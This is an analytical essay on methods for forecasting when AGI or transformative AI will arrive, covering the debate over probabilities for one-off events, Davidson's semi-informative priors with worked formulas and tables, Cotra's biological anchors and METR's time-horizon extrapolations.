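Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, such as draws of a ball from an urn. Nobody can repeat the years up to 2050 to see how often people land on Mars, so a frequentist may say that "45% by 2050" is meaningless.

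Alexander replies that people need to say such things anyway. A panel of engineers might call a landing on Mars by 2050 "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the probabilities are very different. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could describe both.

He also argues that forecasters can give a number without claiming to know more than they do. You would give heads a 50% chance if a coin were fair, and also if you suspected it was biased but had no idea which way. The number is how likely you think heads is, and people can ask separately how much evidence you have for it.

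The evidence behind the number matters to someone who has to act on it. Suppose you know that the biased coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but not which side. If the first toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the second rises from 50% to 82%, whereas for the fair coin it stays at 50%. So it might be worth seeing one more toss before betting on the biased coin, but not on the fair one. A government that hears "50% by 2040" needs to know whether further evidence could shift that estimate, as it does for the biased coin. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain this, and Alexander does not object to anyone asking.

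Alexander's best example is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose the team says there is a 17% chance that Congress will impeach President Biden. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better than one who guessed. If someone insists that 17% is still not a real probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He then gives his own estimates of 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100. But the 17% was useful because of the team's record on similar political questions, and no such record supports the other two numbers.

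Alexander also says that somebody who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find this absurd, which he takes as a sign that they do know something, for example that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. But the 50% rule for total ignorance fails when the question is about dates. If a person gave superintelligence a 50% chance of first arriving in the 2030s, 50% in the 2040s and 50% in the 2050s, the probabilities would add up to 150%. To avoid this, the person has to decide how to divide up the future, and total ignorance gives them no basis for choosing. Alexander's broader point still holds, because nobody is that ignorant about AI.

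Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander. They don't deny that one-off events can have probabilities, but they say the probabilities people quote for human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use.

Molly Hickman disputes that conclusion in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She was a product manager at Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts, and she discloses this at the start. Her first objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words rather than numbers. For example, they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much.

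She also values watching forecasts change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% mid-month, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success, chosen in hindsight, on a question settled within three months, but it shows how a forecast can convey a growing danger when headlines conflict.

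In Hickman's other example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that these revisions show where the two disagree.

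The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put the overall risk at one in 100,000 or more (0.01 × 0.001), which is at least ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the person had only said "very unlikely", so it rather helps Hickman's case.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptical group's. Hickman thinks this gap mostly reflects different views of how the world works, and that it is no reason to stop giving numbers. She's right that the gap doesn't make the numbers meaningless, but an official still has to decide whose view to act on.

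### Who has to prove what

Sceptics about early dates have the same problem, because "not before 2050" is also a forecast, and no past arrivals of superintelligence support either it or "by 2030". The sceptic can point out that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s without success. That is good evidence against AGI arriving next month, but much weaker evidence against it arriving within the next thirty years.

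A government also cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Suppose that preparing for superintelligence would cost $1 billion, and would save $20 billion if superintelligence arrived by 2035 and nothing otherwise. Preparing is then worth the money if the chance of arrival by 2035 is above 5%. A government that decides it isn't worth the money is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states an estimate.

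Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of justifying estimates falls on people who want governments to restrict others' freedom, not on those who want to leave things alone. This is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is far away. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) sets out their separate arguments for expecting slow change.

Karnofsky uses "burden of proof" differently, to mean the evidence needed to overcome a low prior. He once shared the reaction that it's too wild to claim AI will transform the world this century, and he thinks such reactions usually come from a simple way of looking at things that makes the claim seem very unlikely. When a founder says a startup will become the next Google, for example, we remember that almost no startups do. This gives us a low prior, which the founder needs evidence to overcome.

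Karnofsky then applies this to his own claim that there is a 15–30% chance that the present century is the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on how one defines "human". If humanity's future is as long as its past, a randomly chosen century has between a one-in-1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. He replies that ours is plainly not a random century, since the world economy has grown more in the last two than in all the rest of history. He argues for a prior of about one in 1,000, and concedes that this is still far below his estimate. To reach 15%, he would need evidence about 175 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong.

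Karnofsky has much less to prove about the date. He cites a report by Tom Davidson that deliberately ignores almost everything about AI except how long and how hard people have been trying to build it, and that gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2060. Moving from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence that is only about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. Karnofsky discloses that the report came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization he co-led at the time. A sceptic who thinks Davidson's prior is too high will want stronger evidence.

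Karnofsky distrusts priors that would rule out almost any dramatic claim. Presumably somebody will live in the most important century, he says, and we should be suspicious of reasoning that would always persuade those people that they didn't. This objection isn't decisive, because the same reasoning would be correct for everyone in any other century. The objection matters more if the mistake would seriously harm the few people who made it.

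Karnofsky asks how much evidence should change a person's mind, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor ask what would entitle a government to restrict people. Someone can accept both standards. They might be persuaded that there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and still think this belief is too controversial to justify banning AI research.

### Planning without an agreed number

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They advise using forecasts to structure scenarios and not as "point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They need only judge that it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle unprepared.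 The report recommends preparing for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. It discloses that language models drafted most of its text and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

Sarma and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' criticism. They say that nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts, because AGI has not arrived, and that good calibration on short, precise questions may not extend to long, vague ones. They rate specific predicted dates as a weak signal. They have more confidence in trends in computing power, the amount companies are investing, and the shift of several kinds of forecast to earlier dates. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict a date. They also point out that forecasts can affect what they predict, because optimism about AI attracts money and talented people, which may speed it up.

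The report recommends spending on things that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. It also recommends deciding in advance which events should make officials think again, for instance AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

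This approach works well where the range of estimates doesn't affect the decision. In the example of the $1 billion programme, officials who put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 10% and those who put it at 60% can agree to go ahead. But an official who puts it at 1% will disagree with one who puts it at 10%, and calling the scenario "plausible" won't resolve the disagreement. Planners also have to leave some scenarios out. They don't prepare for an alien landing, presumably because they think it much less likely than a war over Taiwan.

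Waiting for warning signs has a similar limit. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. A government that wants to guard against this has to start spending before the signs appear, and it needs at least a rough probability of AGI arriving that soon to decide how much to spend.

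## Reference classes drawn from technologies that people set out to build

Nobody has built AGI, but people have set out to build many other things that didn't exist yet, and they often succeeded. A forecaster can estimate a base rate from how long those efforts took. Tom Davidson made the fullest attempt at this for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky relied on the result for his prior.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns only how much effort researchers have put in and that they still haven't built AGI. Davidson concludes that in 2021 this person should give AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, though he thinks other plausible assumptions give anything from 1% to 18%. His definition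 of AGI requires programs that cost no more than a human doing the same work.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts with a puzzle from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? If N is 3, the sun has risen on 100% of the days so far, but you still shouldn't be certain that it will rise on the fourth.

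Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises. You get the same answer if you imagine two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the share of days on which the sun rose.

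We can apply Laplace's rule to AGI by counting years of failure instead of sunrises. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Adding Laplace's two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, gives one success in 66, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. Over the 16 years from 2021 through 2036, the chance is about 20%.

This figure is too high because the rule starts from an absurdly optimistic prior. Before any research has been done, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, even though ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule lowers the probability only in response to the failures since 1956, so some of the initial optimism remains in the 2020 estimate.

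The rule has a similar problem with a building that has stood for one month. It gives an even chance that somebody will knock the building down within about a month, although anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to stand for years.

The answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, and nothing about AI makes one length the right choice. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%. If each attempt lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

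### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson repairs the rule by changing the imaginary observations. He keeps Laplace's one success but adds more failures, so that the calculation starts from a realistic view of how hard AGI is. With *b* imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, is

f = 1/(b + 1)

which means that b = 1/f − 1. Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1 and f is 1/2. If f is 1/300, b is 299.

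Each real year of failure adds one more failure to the count. After *n* of them, the chance of success in the following year is 1/(b + n + 1). To find the chance of failing for *k* more years in a row, multiply the chances of failing in each year. Nearly everything cancels:

(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + k − 1)/(b + n + k) = (b + n)/(b + n + k)

The chance that AGI arrives at some point in those *k* years is whatever is left:

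k/(b + n + k)

This formula follows from the update rule in Davidson's appendix and reproduces all eight results in his table for calendar years, though he doesn't print it in this form. At the end of 2020, n was 64 and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. With f at 1/300, the chance is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, six of those 16 years will have passed. Then n is 70, k is 10, and the chance is 10/379, or 2.6%.

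| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having less time left, and very little from six more years of failure. If the forecaster again looks 16 years ahead, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2042, the chance is 16/385, which also rounds to 4.2%.

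This formula quantifies the sceptics' point about the failures since the 1950s. With f at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that failure so far is a reason to doubt very early dates, but that it can't justify a very low probability by itself. To get down to 1% by 2036 with this formula, a sceptic needs b to be about 1,500. Because b is also the number of years within which AGI has an even chance of arriving, the sceptic would have to start in 1956 with the belief that AGI might well take 1,500 years. There may be good reasons for that belief, but they would have to be reasons other than the failures since 1956.

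The number of imaginary successes also affects the estimate, because it determines how quickly failure lowers it. Suppose f is 1/100 and researchers then fail for a hundred years. The annual chance falls to 1/200 with one imaginary success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks a hundred failures should lower the estimate more than they do with ten successes and less than they do with a tenth of one, and he prefers values between a half and one. At f = 1/300, choosing a half instead of one lowers the 2021 result from 4.2% to 3.6%, so this choice matters much less than the choice of f.

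### What the past cases suggest

Forecasters can calculate f from a record of past projects. If a quarter of comparable projects succeeded within 20 years, then 20/(b + 20) must equal 1/4, so b is 60 and f is 1/61. Davidson says he made up these figures to illustrate the method. The method also solves the problem of units, because "a quarter within 20 years" means the same thing whether one counts in years or months.

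For AGI, Davidson uses four reference classes and gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. His supplement on this class, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, counts a goal as feasible if a large share of experts say it will be possible eventually and a reasonable share say it may be possible within decades. AGI qualifies, since it has been a goal of AI research from the beginning and about forty organizations were working on it. Davidson lists 11 past successes from fields such as physics, medicine, transport and energy, and half of them took 75 years or less.

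He draws three values of f from this class. He thinks it would be unreasonable to give such a field less than a 3% chance of success in its first hundred years, so f should be above 1/3000. His conservative estimate is a 25% chance in a hundred years, or f = 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in fifty years, or f of about 1/50.

Another reference class serves as a check on the method. If every ambitious technology had as good a chance as AGI, the formula might predict far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that would transform society, and he expects fewer than 0.5 successes on average in the following ten years. He concludes that f should be below 1/100, or below 1/300 if he expects fewer than 0.25. Ten new projects with f at 1/100 would produce about 0.9 successes on average in their first decade,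 so the 1/100 limit works only if most of the ten have already been failing for a long time. The limits are very rough, and Davidson puts very little stock in the exact numbers.

Davidson also considers technological developments that transformed work and society. He assumes there have been two in history, and that the chance of another in any year depends on how much technology advances that year. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so it must be less likely than a transformation of some kind, which gives an upper limit on f of 1/130. Two cases are very few, and he adds that perhaps no past development had as much impact as AGI would have.

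Mathematics has the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open, without choosing them for their difficulty, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. With f at 1/170, the chance at the end of 2020 of AGI arriving by 2036 would have been 6.4%. But proving a theorem isn't much like building a machine, and Davidson considers this class the least informative of the four.

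He uses judgement rather than a formula to combine the classes, and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability. His best single guess is 1/300, "perhaps higher", and he thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to defend. Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, explains the method in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), but mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

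Davidson also argues against high values of f without relying on a list of past projects. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. If they also thought that a possible AGI had f = 1/10, the absence of AGI by 2020 would be very surprising and should raise that 20% to 67%. With f at 1/300, the absence would not be surprising, and the 20% would rise only to 23%. Davidson finds the jump to 67% implausible, so he rejects the high f that leads to it. Someone who suspects that AGI is impossible could accept the jump.

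### Counting effort instead of years

In 1956 only a few people worked on AI, and by 2019 more than 20,000 were publishing research on it. Counting by calendar years treats 1957 and 2019 as equally good chances of success. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation using two measures of effort instead of calendar years, and both give a higher probability.

He first counts researchers' working years. An attempt, or trial, is now a 1% increase in the total working years researchers have put into AI. He uses percentages because he thinks each 1% advance in AI technology is about equally likely to produce AGI. In the economist Charles Jones's model of research, the level of technology (A) rises as a power of the total research done so far (R), so that A = kRᵐ. Each 1% increase in total research then improves the technology by a fixed percentage, whether the field is small or large.

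To find f for these trials, Davidson asks how fast a typical field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he treats a year of growth at that rate as one ordinary year. He puts the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown that fast for two decades. At 11%, a field goes through about two and a half times as many 1% increases in a year as it would at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 160 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more chances:

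40/(299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

Faster growth adds chances for AGI to succeed, but it also raises the number of past failures from 64 to 160. With f this low, failures have little effect on the estimate, so the extra chances matter more. The result is sensitive to the growth rate assumed to be typical. If that rate is 8.6%, the chance falls from 8% to about 5%.

Davidson then counts computing power, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. His count runs from the computation one dollar would buy in 1956 to the amount used for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. Computing also became about a hundred billion times cheaper over that period, so the total increase was more than 17 factors of ten.

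Davidson also has to decide how increases in computing power compare with increases in research. He cites an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. Over the same period, the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. On that assumption, each tenfold increase in computing power counts for about as much as 11 ordinary years.

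The rest depends on spending. Davidson assumes that computing will become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 7% if the most expensive AI system by that year uses $100 million worth of computing power, and about 12% if it uses $100 billion worth.

He gets higher figures when he uses estimates from biology. He estimates how much computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, and how much all animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution. In one version of the calculation, he assumes an even chance that AGI will have arrived by the time an AI system uses the first amount, and in another he assumes the same for the second. In the evolution version, he also starts counting failures only once a system has used as much computation as a brain does in two weeks. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that much, so there had been few failures to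 count by 2020. When he averages the biological versions with the earlier ones, he gets a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

Narayanan and Kapoor called these brain comparisons tenuous, and Davidson admits that they depart from the spirit of his report, which was supposed to ignore how AGI might work. They also have a large effect on his answer. Without them, his central estimate from computing power would have been about 10%.

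For his overall estimate, Davidson imagines someone in 1956 who gives 30% weight each to hypotheses based on calendar years, researchers and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight towards the hypotheses under which AGI was less likely to arrive by 2020. This gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The low estimate of 1% comes from setting f at 1/1000, ignoring computing power and assuming a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate of 18% comes from setting f at 1/100, giving most weight to researchers and computing power, and mostly counting failures only from about 2000 onwards. Davidson regards both as quite extreme, since each depends on several separate assumptions that all move the estimate in the same direction.

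### When the attempts began, and whether the odds stay the same

The formula needs a first year, which could be earlier than 1956. Engineers built the first digital computers in the 1940s, and philosophers were trying to represent reasoning with symbols by about 1650. One could even say that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would add almost 7,000 failures and reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%.

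Davidson replies that a year in the Bronze Age offered less chance of inventing AGI than a year in the 1990s. If each year counts in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to about 140 to 220 modern ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3%, not far below the original 4.2%. Starting the count in 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a human brain, raises the chance only to 4.8%.

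The start date matters more to someone who thinks AGI is fairly easy. With f at 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 8.9% to 12%. If that person counts researchers instead of years and thinks their number is growing by 16% a year, the same move raises the chance from 15% to 25%.

A more serious objection is that the formula treats each year as a repeat of the same trial, whereas later discoveries in research build on earlier ones. The formula makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, even though nobody could have built it then. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, were among those who raised this problem.

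Davidson tests a version of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. Researchers need time to finish everything, so success in the early years becomes very unlikely and more of the 25% falls in later years. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He gets a similar pattern when the achievements have to come in order.

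So the objection is right about 1957 but doesn't lower the forecast for 2036. That result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remain. Suppose we learned that exactly three were left, that they were unrelated, and that researchers had been failing at each since 1956. Even with Laplace's very generous f of 1/2, each would have only a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, and the chance of achieving all three would be 0.8%. If we learned instead that only one easy step was left, the chance would be much higher than any figure in the table. Davidson deliberately excludes this kind of information.

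### Who chose the cases

Davidson chose his four classes because he could get a number from them, and he says they aren't necessarily the most relevant. He calls all his arguments for particular values of f "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Raising f from a third of 1/300 to three times 1/300 increases the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from under 2% to about 9%.

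The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed the work before it came out. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with others whose readers have to dig for them. Davidson's published summary states his main assumptions. A reader who wants to challenge the forecast would do best to start with f because, as Epoch AI points out, the results depend very heavily on it, and Davidson chose it by subjectively selecting reference classes.

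His reviewers suggested other classes, including the time from a technology's first conception to its realization. By this measure, computers took roughly a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight took more than two thousand years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. If a century were typical, f would be about 1/100 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been about 9%. If two thousand years were typical, the chance would have been less than 1%. Hardly anyone worked seriously on flying machines for most of those two thousand years, so the gap between these estimates mainly reflects what counts as trying to build a technology.

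Reviewers also proposed a reference class of very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last. Davidson doesn't work out a value of f for this class, but it would presumably be much lower than 1/300. He would say that AGI doesn't belong in it, because a serious field is working on AGI, most experts think it is possible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, whereas there is no known example of an immortal person.

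That reply is reasonable, but the definition of "feasible" is partly circular. A technology gets into Davidson's main class only if a fair number of experts think it may be possible within decades. Such technologies are more likely to be close to success, so they will tend to have short completion times. Davidson also says his method leaves out AI researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive, yet those beliefs help determine which class AGI goes into.

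People also remember successes better than failures. A list of great technological achievements won't include the fields that gave up, and Davidson's 11 examples are all successes. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years makes f about 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10%. Davidson accepts the bias and says his conservative estimate of 1/300 is meant to correct for it.

At least six of his 11 successes came within a hundred years. For six successes to make up only 25% of all attempts, there would have to be 24 attempts, so the correction implies at least 13 that aren't on his list and didn't succeed within a century. That is a substantial allowance for forgotten failures, but nobody has counted them. If there were 50 forgotten failures, the rate would be about 10% in a hundred years and f would be about 1/900.

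Davidson's judgements are also too rough to distinguish AGI from something slightly easier or harder. He says that his main class is less relevant to superintelligent AI than to AGI, because a field that is trying to match human abilities isn't necessarily trying to far exceed them. His figures therefore can't be used directly as a base rate for superintelligence. Anyone who expects AGI to come first can treat them as an upper limit, but still has to estimate how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

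Historians could reduce some of these doubts. Davidson suggests collecting ambitious goals that were as central to other fields as AGI is to AI, and counting how many were reached. He also suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, and testing whether his method would have given well-calibrated forecasts for them. He had done neither when he published. Until somebody does, his method is a careful way to turn opinions about past projects into a forecast, but it has no track record.

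This reference class partly answers the charge that there is no base rate. Davidson's outer limits for f, 1/3000 and 1/50, give chances of AGI by 2036 that differ by a factor of 24, far more than the variation Narayanan and Kapoor described for car insurers. But even the higher chance, 12%, is far below 50%, so someone who says that AGI is more likely than not by 2036 can't be relying on the history of ambitious technologies alone.

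### What the method leaves out

The formula doesn't account for how close researchers are to AGI. At the end of 2026 it gives 2.6%, and it would give the same figure whether the best AI system could only play draughts or could already do most of a scientist's job. Davidson excludes all evidence about what AI systems have achieved, how they compare with people, and how much of the work is done. He acknowledges that some people will consider this the most important evidence.

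In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were clearly not about to run companies, write novels or do scientific research. He suggested that readers who could rule out AGI until the end of 2025 should count those years as failures in advance. That lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Those years have now passed, so his full method gives roughly 4.6% at the end of 2025, if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew about as he expected. Another year without AGI lowers this slightly. The 2.6% is lower still because it counts only calendar years. If the number of researchers keeps growing by 11% a year, counting by researchers gives about 5% from the end of 2026.

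These are priors, and a forecaster in 2026 still has to update them. To get from 2.6% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Getting to 50% from 4.6% takes a factor of about 21, and getting to 10% from 2.6% takes a factor of about four. A forecaster who gives an early date should be able to say what evidence provides that factor. A sceptic who stops at 2.6% likewise has to defend the assumption that nothing AI systems have done since 1956 makes any difference.

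Davidson's results for researchers and computing power already account for the rapid growth of both. Someone who starts from his 8% or 4.6% and raises it because companies are buying more computing power counts that growth twice, unless it has been faster than Davidson assumed. They can still adjust the figure using evidence of what the systems can do, since none of his figures include it.

Davidson says that his method isn't worth using when better evidence is available. Nobody needs a base rate to forecast the release of a new phone once the company has announced the date. For decades, people could forecast when a chip would hold a given number of transistors by measuring how fast the number was rising and extending the line, without asking how long ambitious technologies usually take. The same approach would work for AGI if we could measure how far AI has come, how fast it is improving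 and how far it still has to go.

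## Forecasts built on measured trends

AI forecasters have no measure of progress as obvious as chipmakers' transistor counts, and no obvious level on any measure that corresponds to AGI, so they have had to argue for their choice of both.

### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used computing power to measure progress and took her benchmarks from biology, so people call her method "biological anchors".

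Davidson later borrowed two of Cotra's marks, a human upbringing and animal evolution. The upbringing mark, one of her lowest, is about 10²⁴ operations, which is what a brain would do in its first billion seconds, or roughly 32 years, if it did about 10¹⁵ a second. The evolution mark, her highest, is 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these two, which were for the computing needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain with the methods of 2020. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. She arrived at roughly an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

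Some of Cotra's assumptions can now be checked. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is about twenty times the upbringing mark, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. Cotra gave that mark about 5% of the weight, so this result is only weak evidence against her forecast.

Her assumption about algorithms was less accurate. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it halves about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. If the rest of her model was right, her date was much too late. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

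Nobody knows whether the rest of the forecast was right. The thresholds are still guesses about how much computation intelligence requires, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to systematically compare such models' forecasts with what happens.

### Progress measured in hours of human work

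A forecaster could know exactly how much computing power a company will buy without knowing what the resulting AI will be able to do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to measure what AI models can do. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

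METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results. Such a curve can have the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *H* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half. If *H* is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

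A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, explains that the tasks come with clear instructions and that a program can score them. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in 12 hours. The people METR times are also new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours and that someone who knew the project might do much faster.

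METR (2026) re-estimated models' horizons in January on a larger set of tasks. The estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve gives very little information about where the top will be. Sceptics such as Modis could reply that this is a reason to be unsure about the top but doesn't justify assuming that there isn't one.

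METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth outside software, including in self-driving and computer use, though the data were less robust and the horizons differed enormously between areas. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

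### Working an extrapolation

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. Going from 12 hours to a working month takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, and going from 12 hours to a working year takes 7.4. The date of each milestone depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
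|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | after 11 months, early 2027 | after 22 months, late 2027 |
| 4 months | after 15 months, May 2027 | after 30 months, mid-2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | after 24 months, early 2028 | after 48 months, early 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few tasks that are hard enough, and 12 hours is not far below that limit. In January the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from under three hours to over twelve.

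In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could plausibly make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size would move every date in the table by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect is larger for later dates. It moves the working-month date by about a year and the working-year date by more than two.

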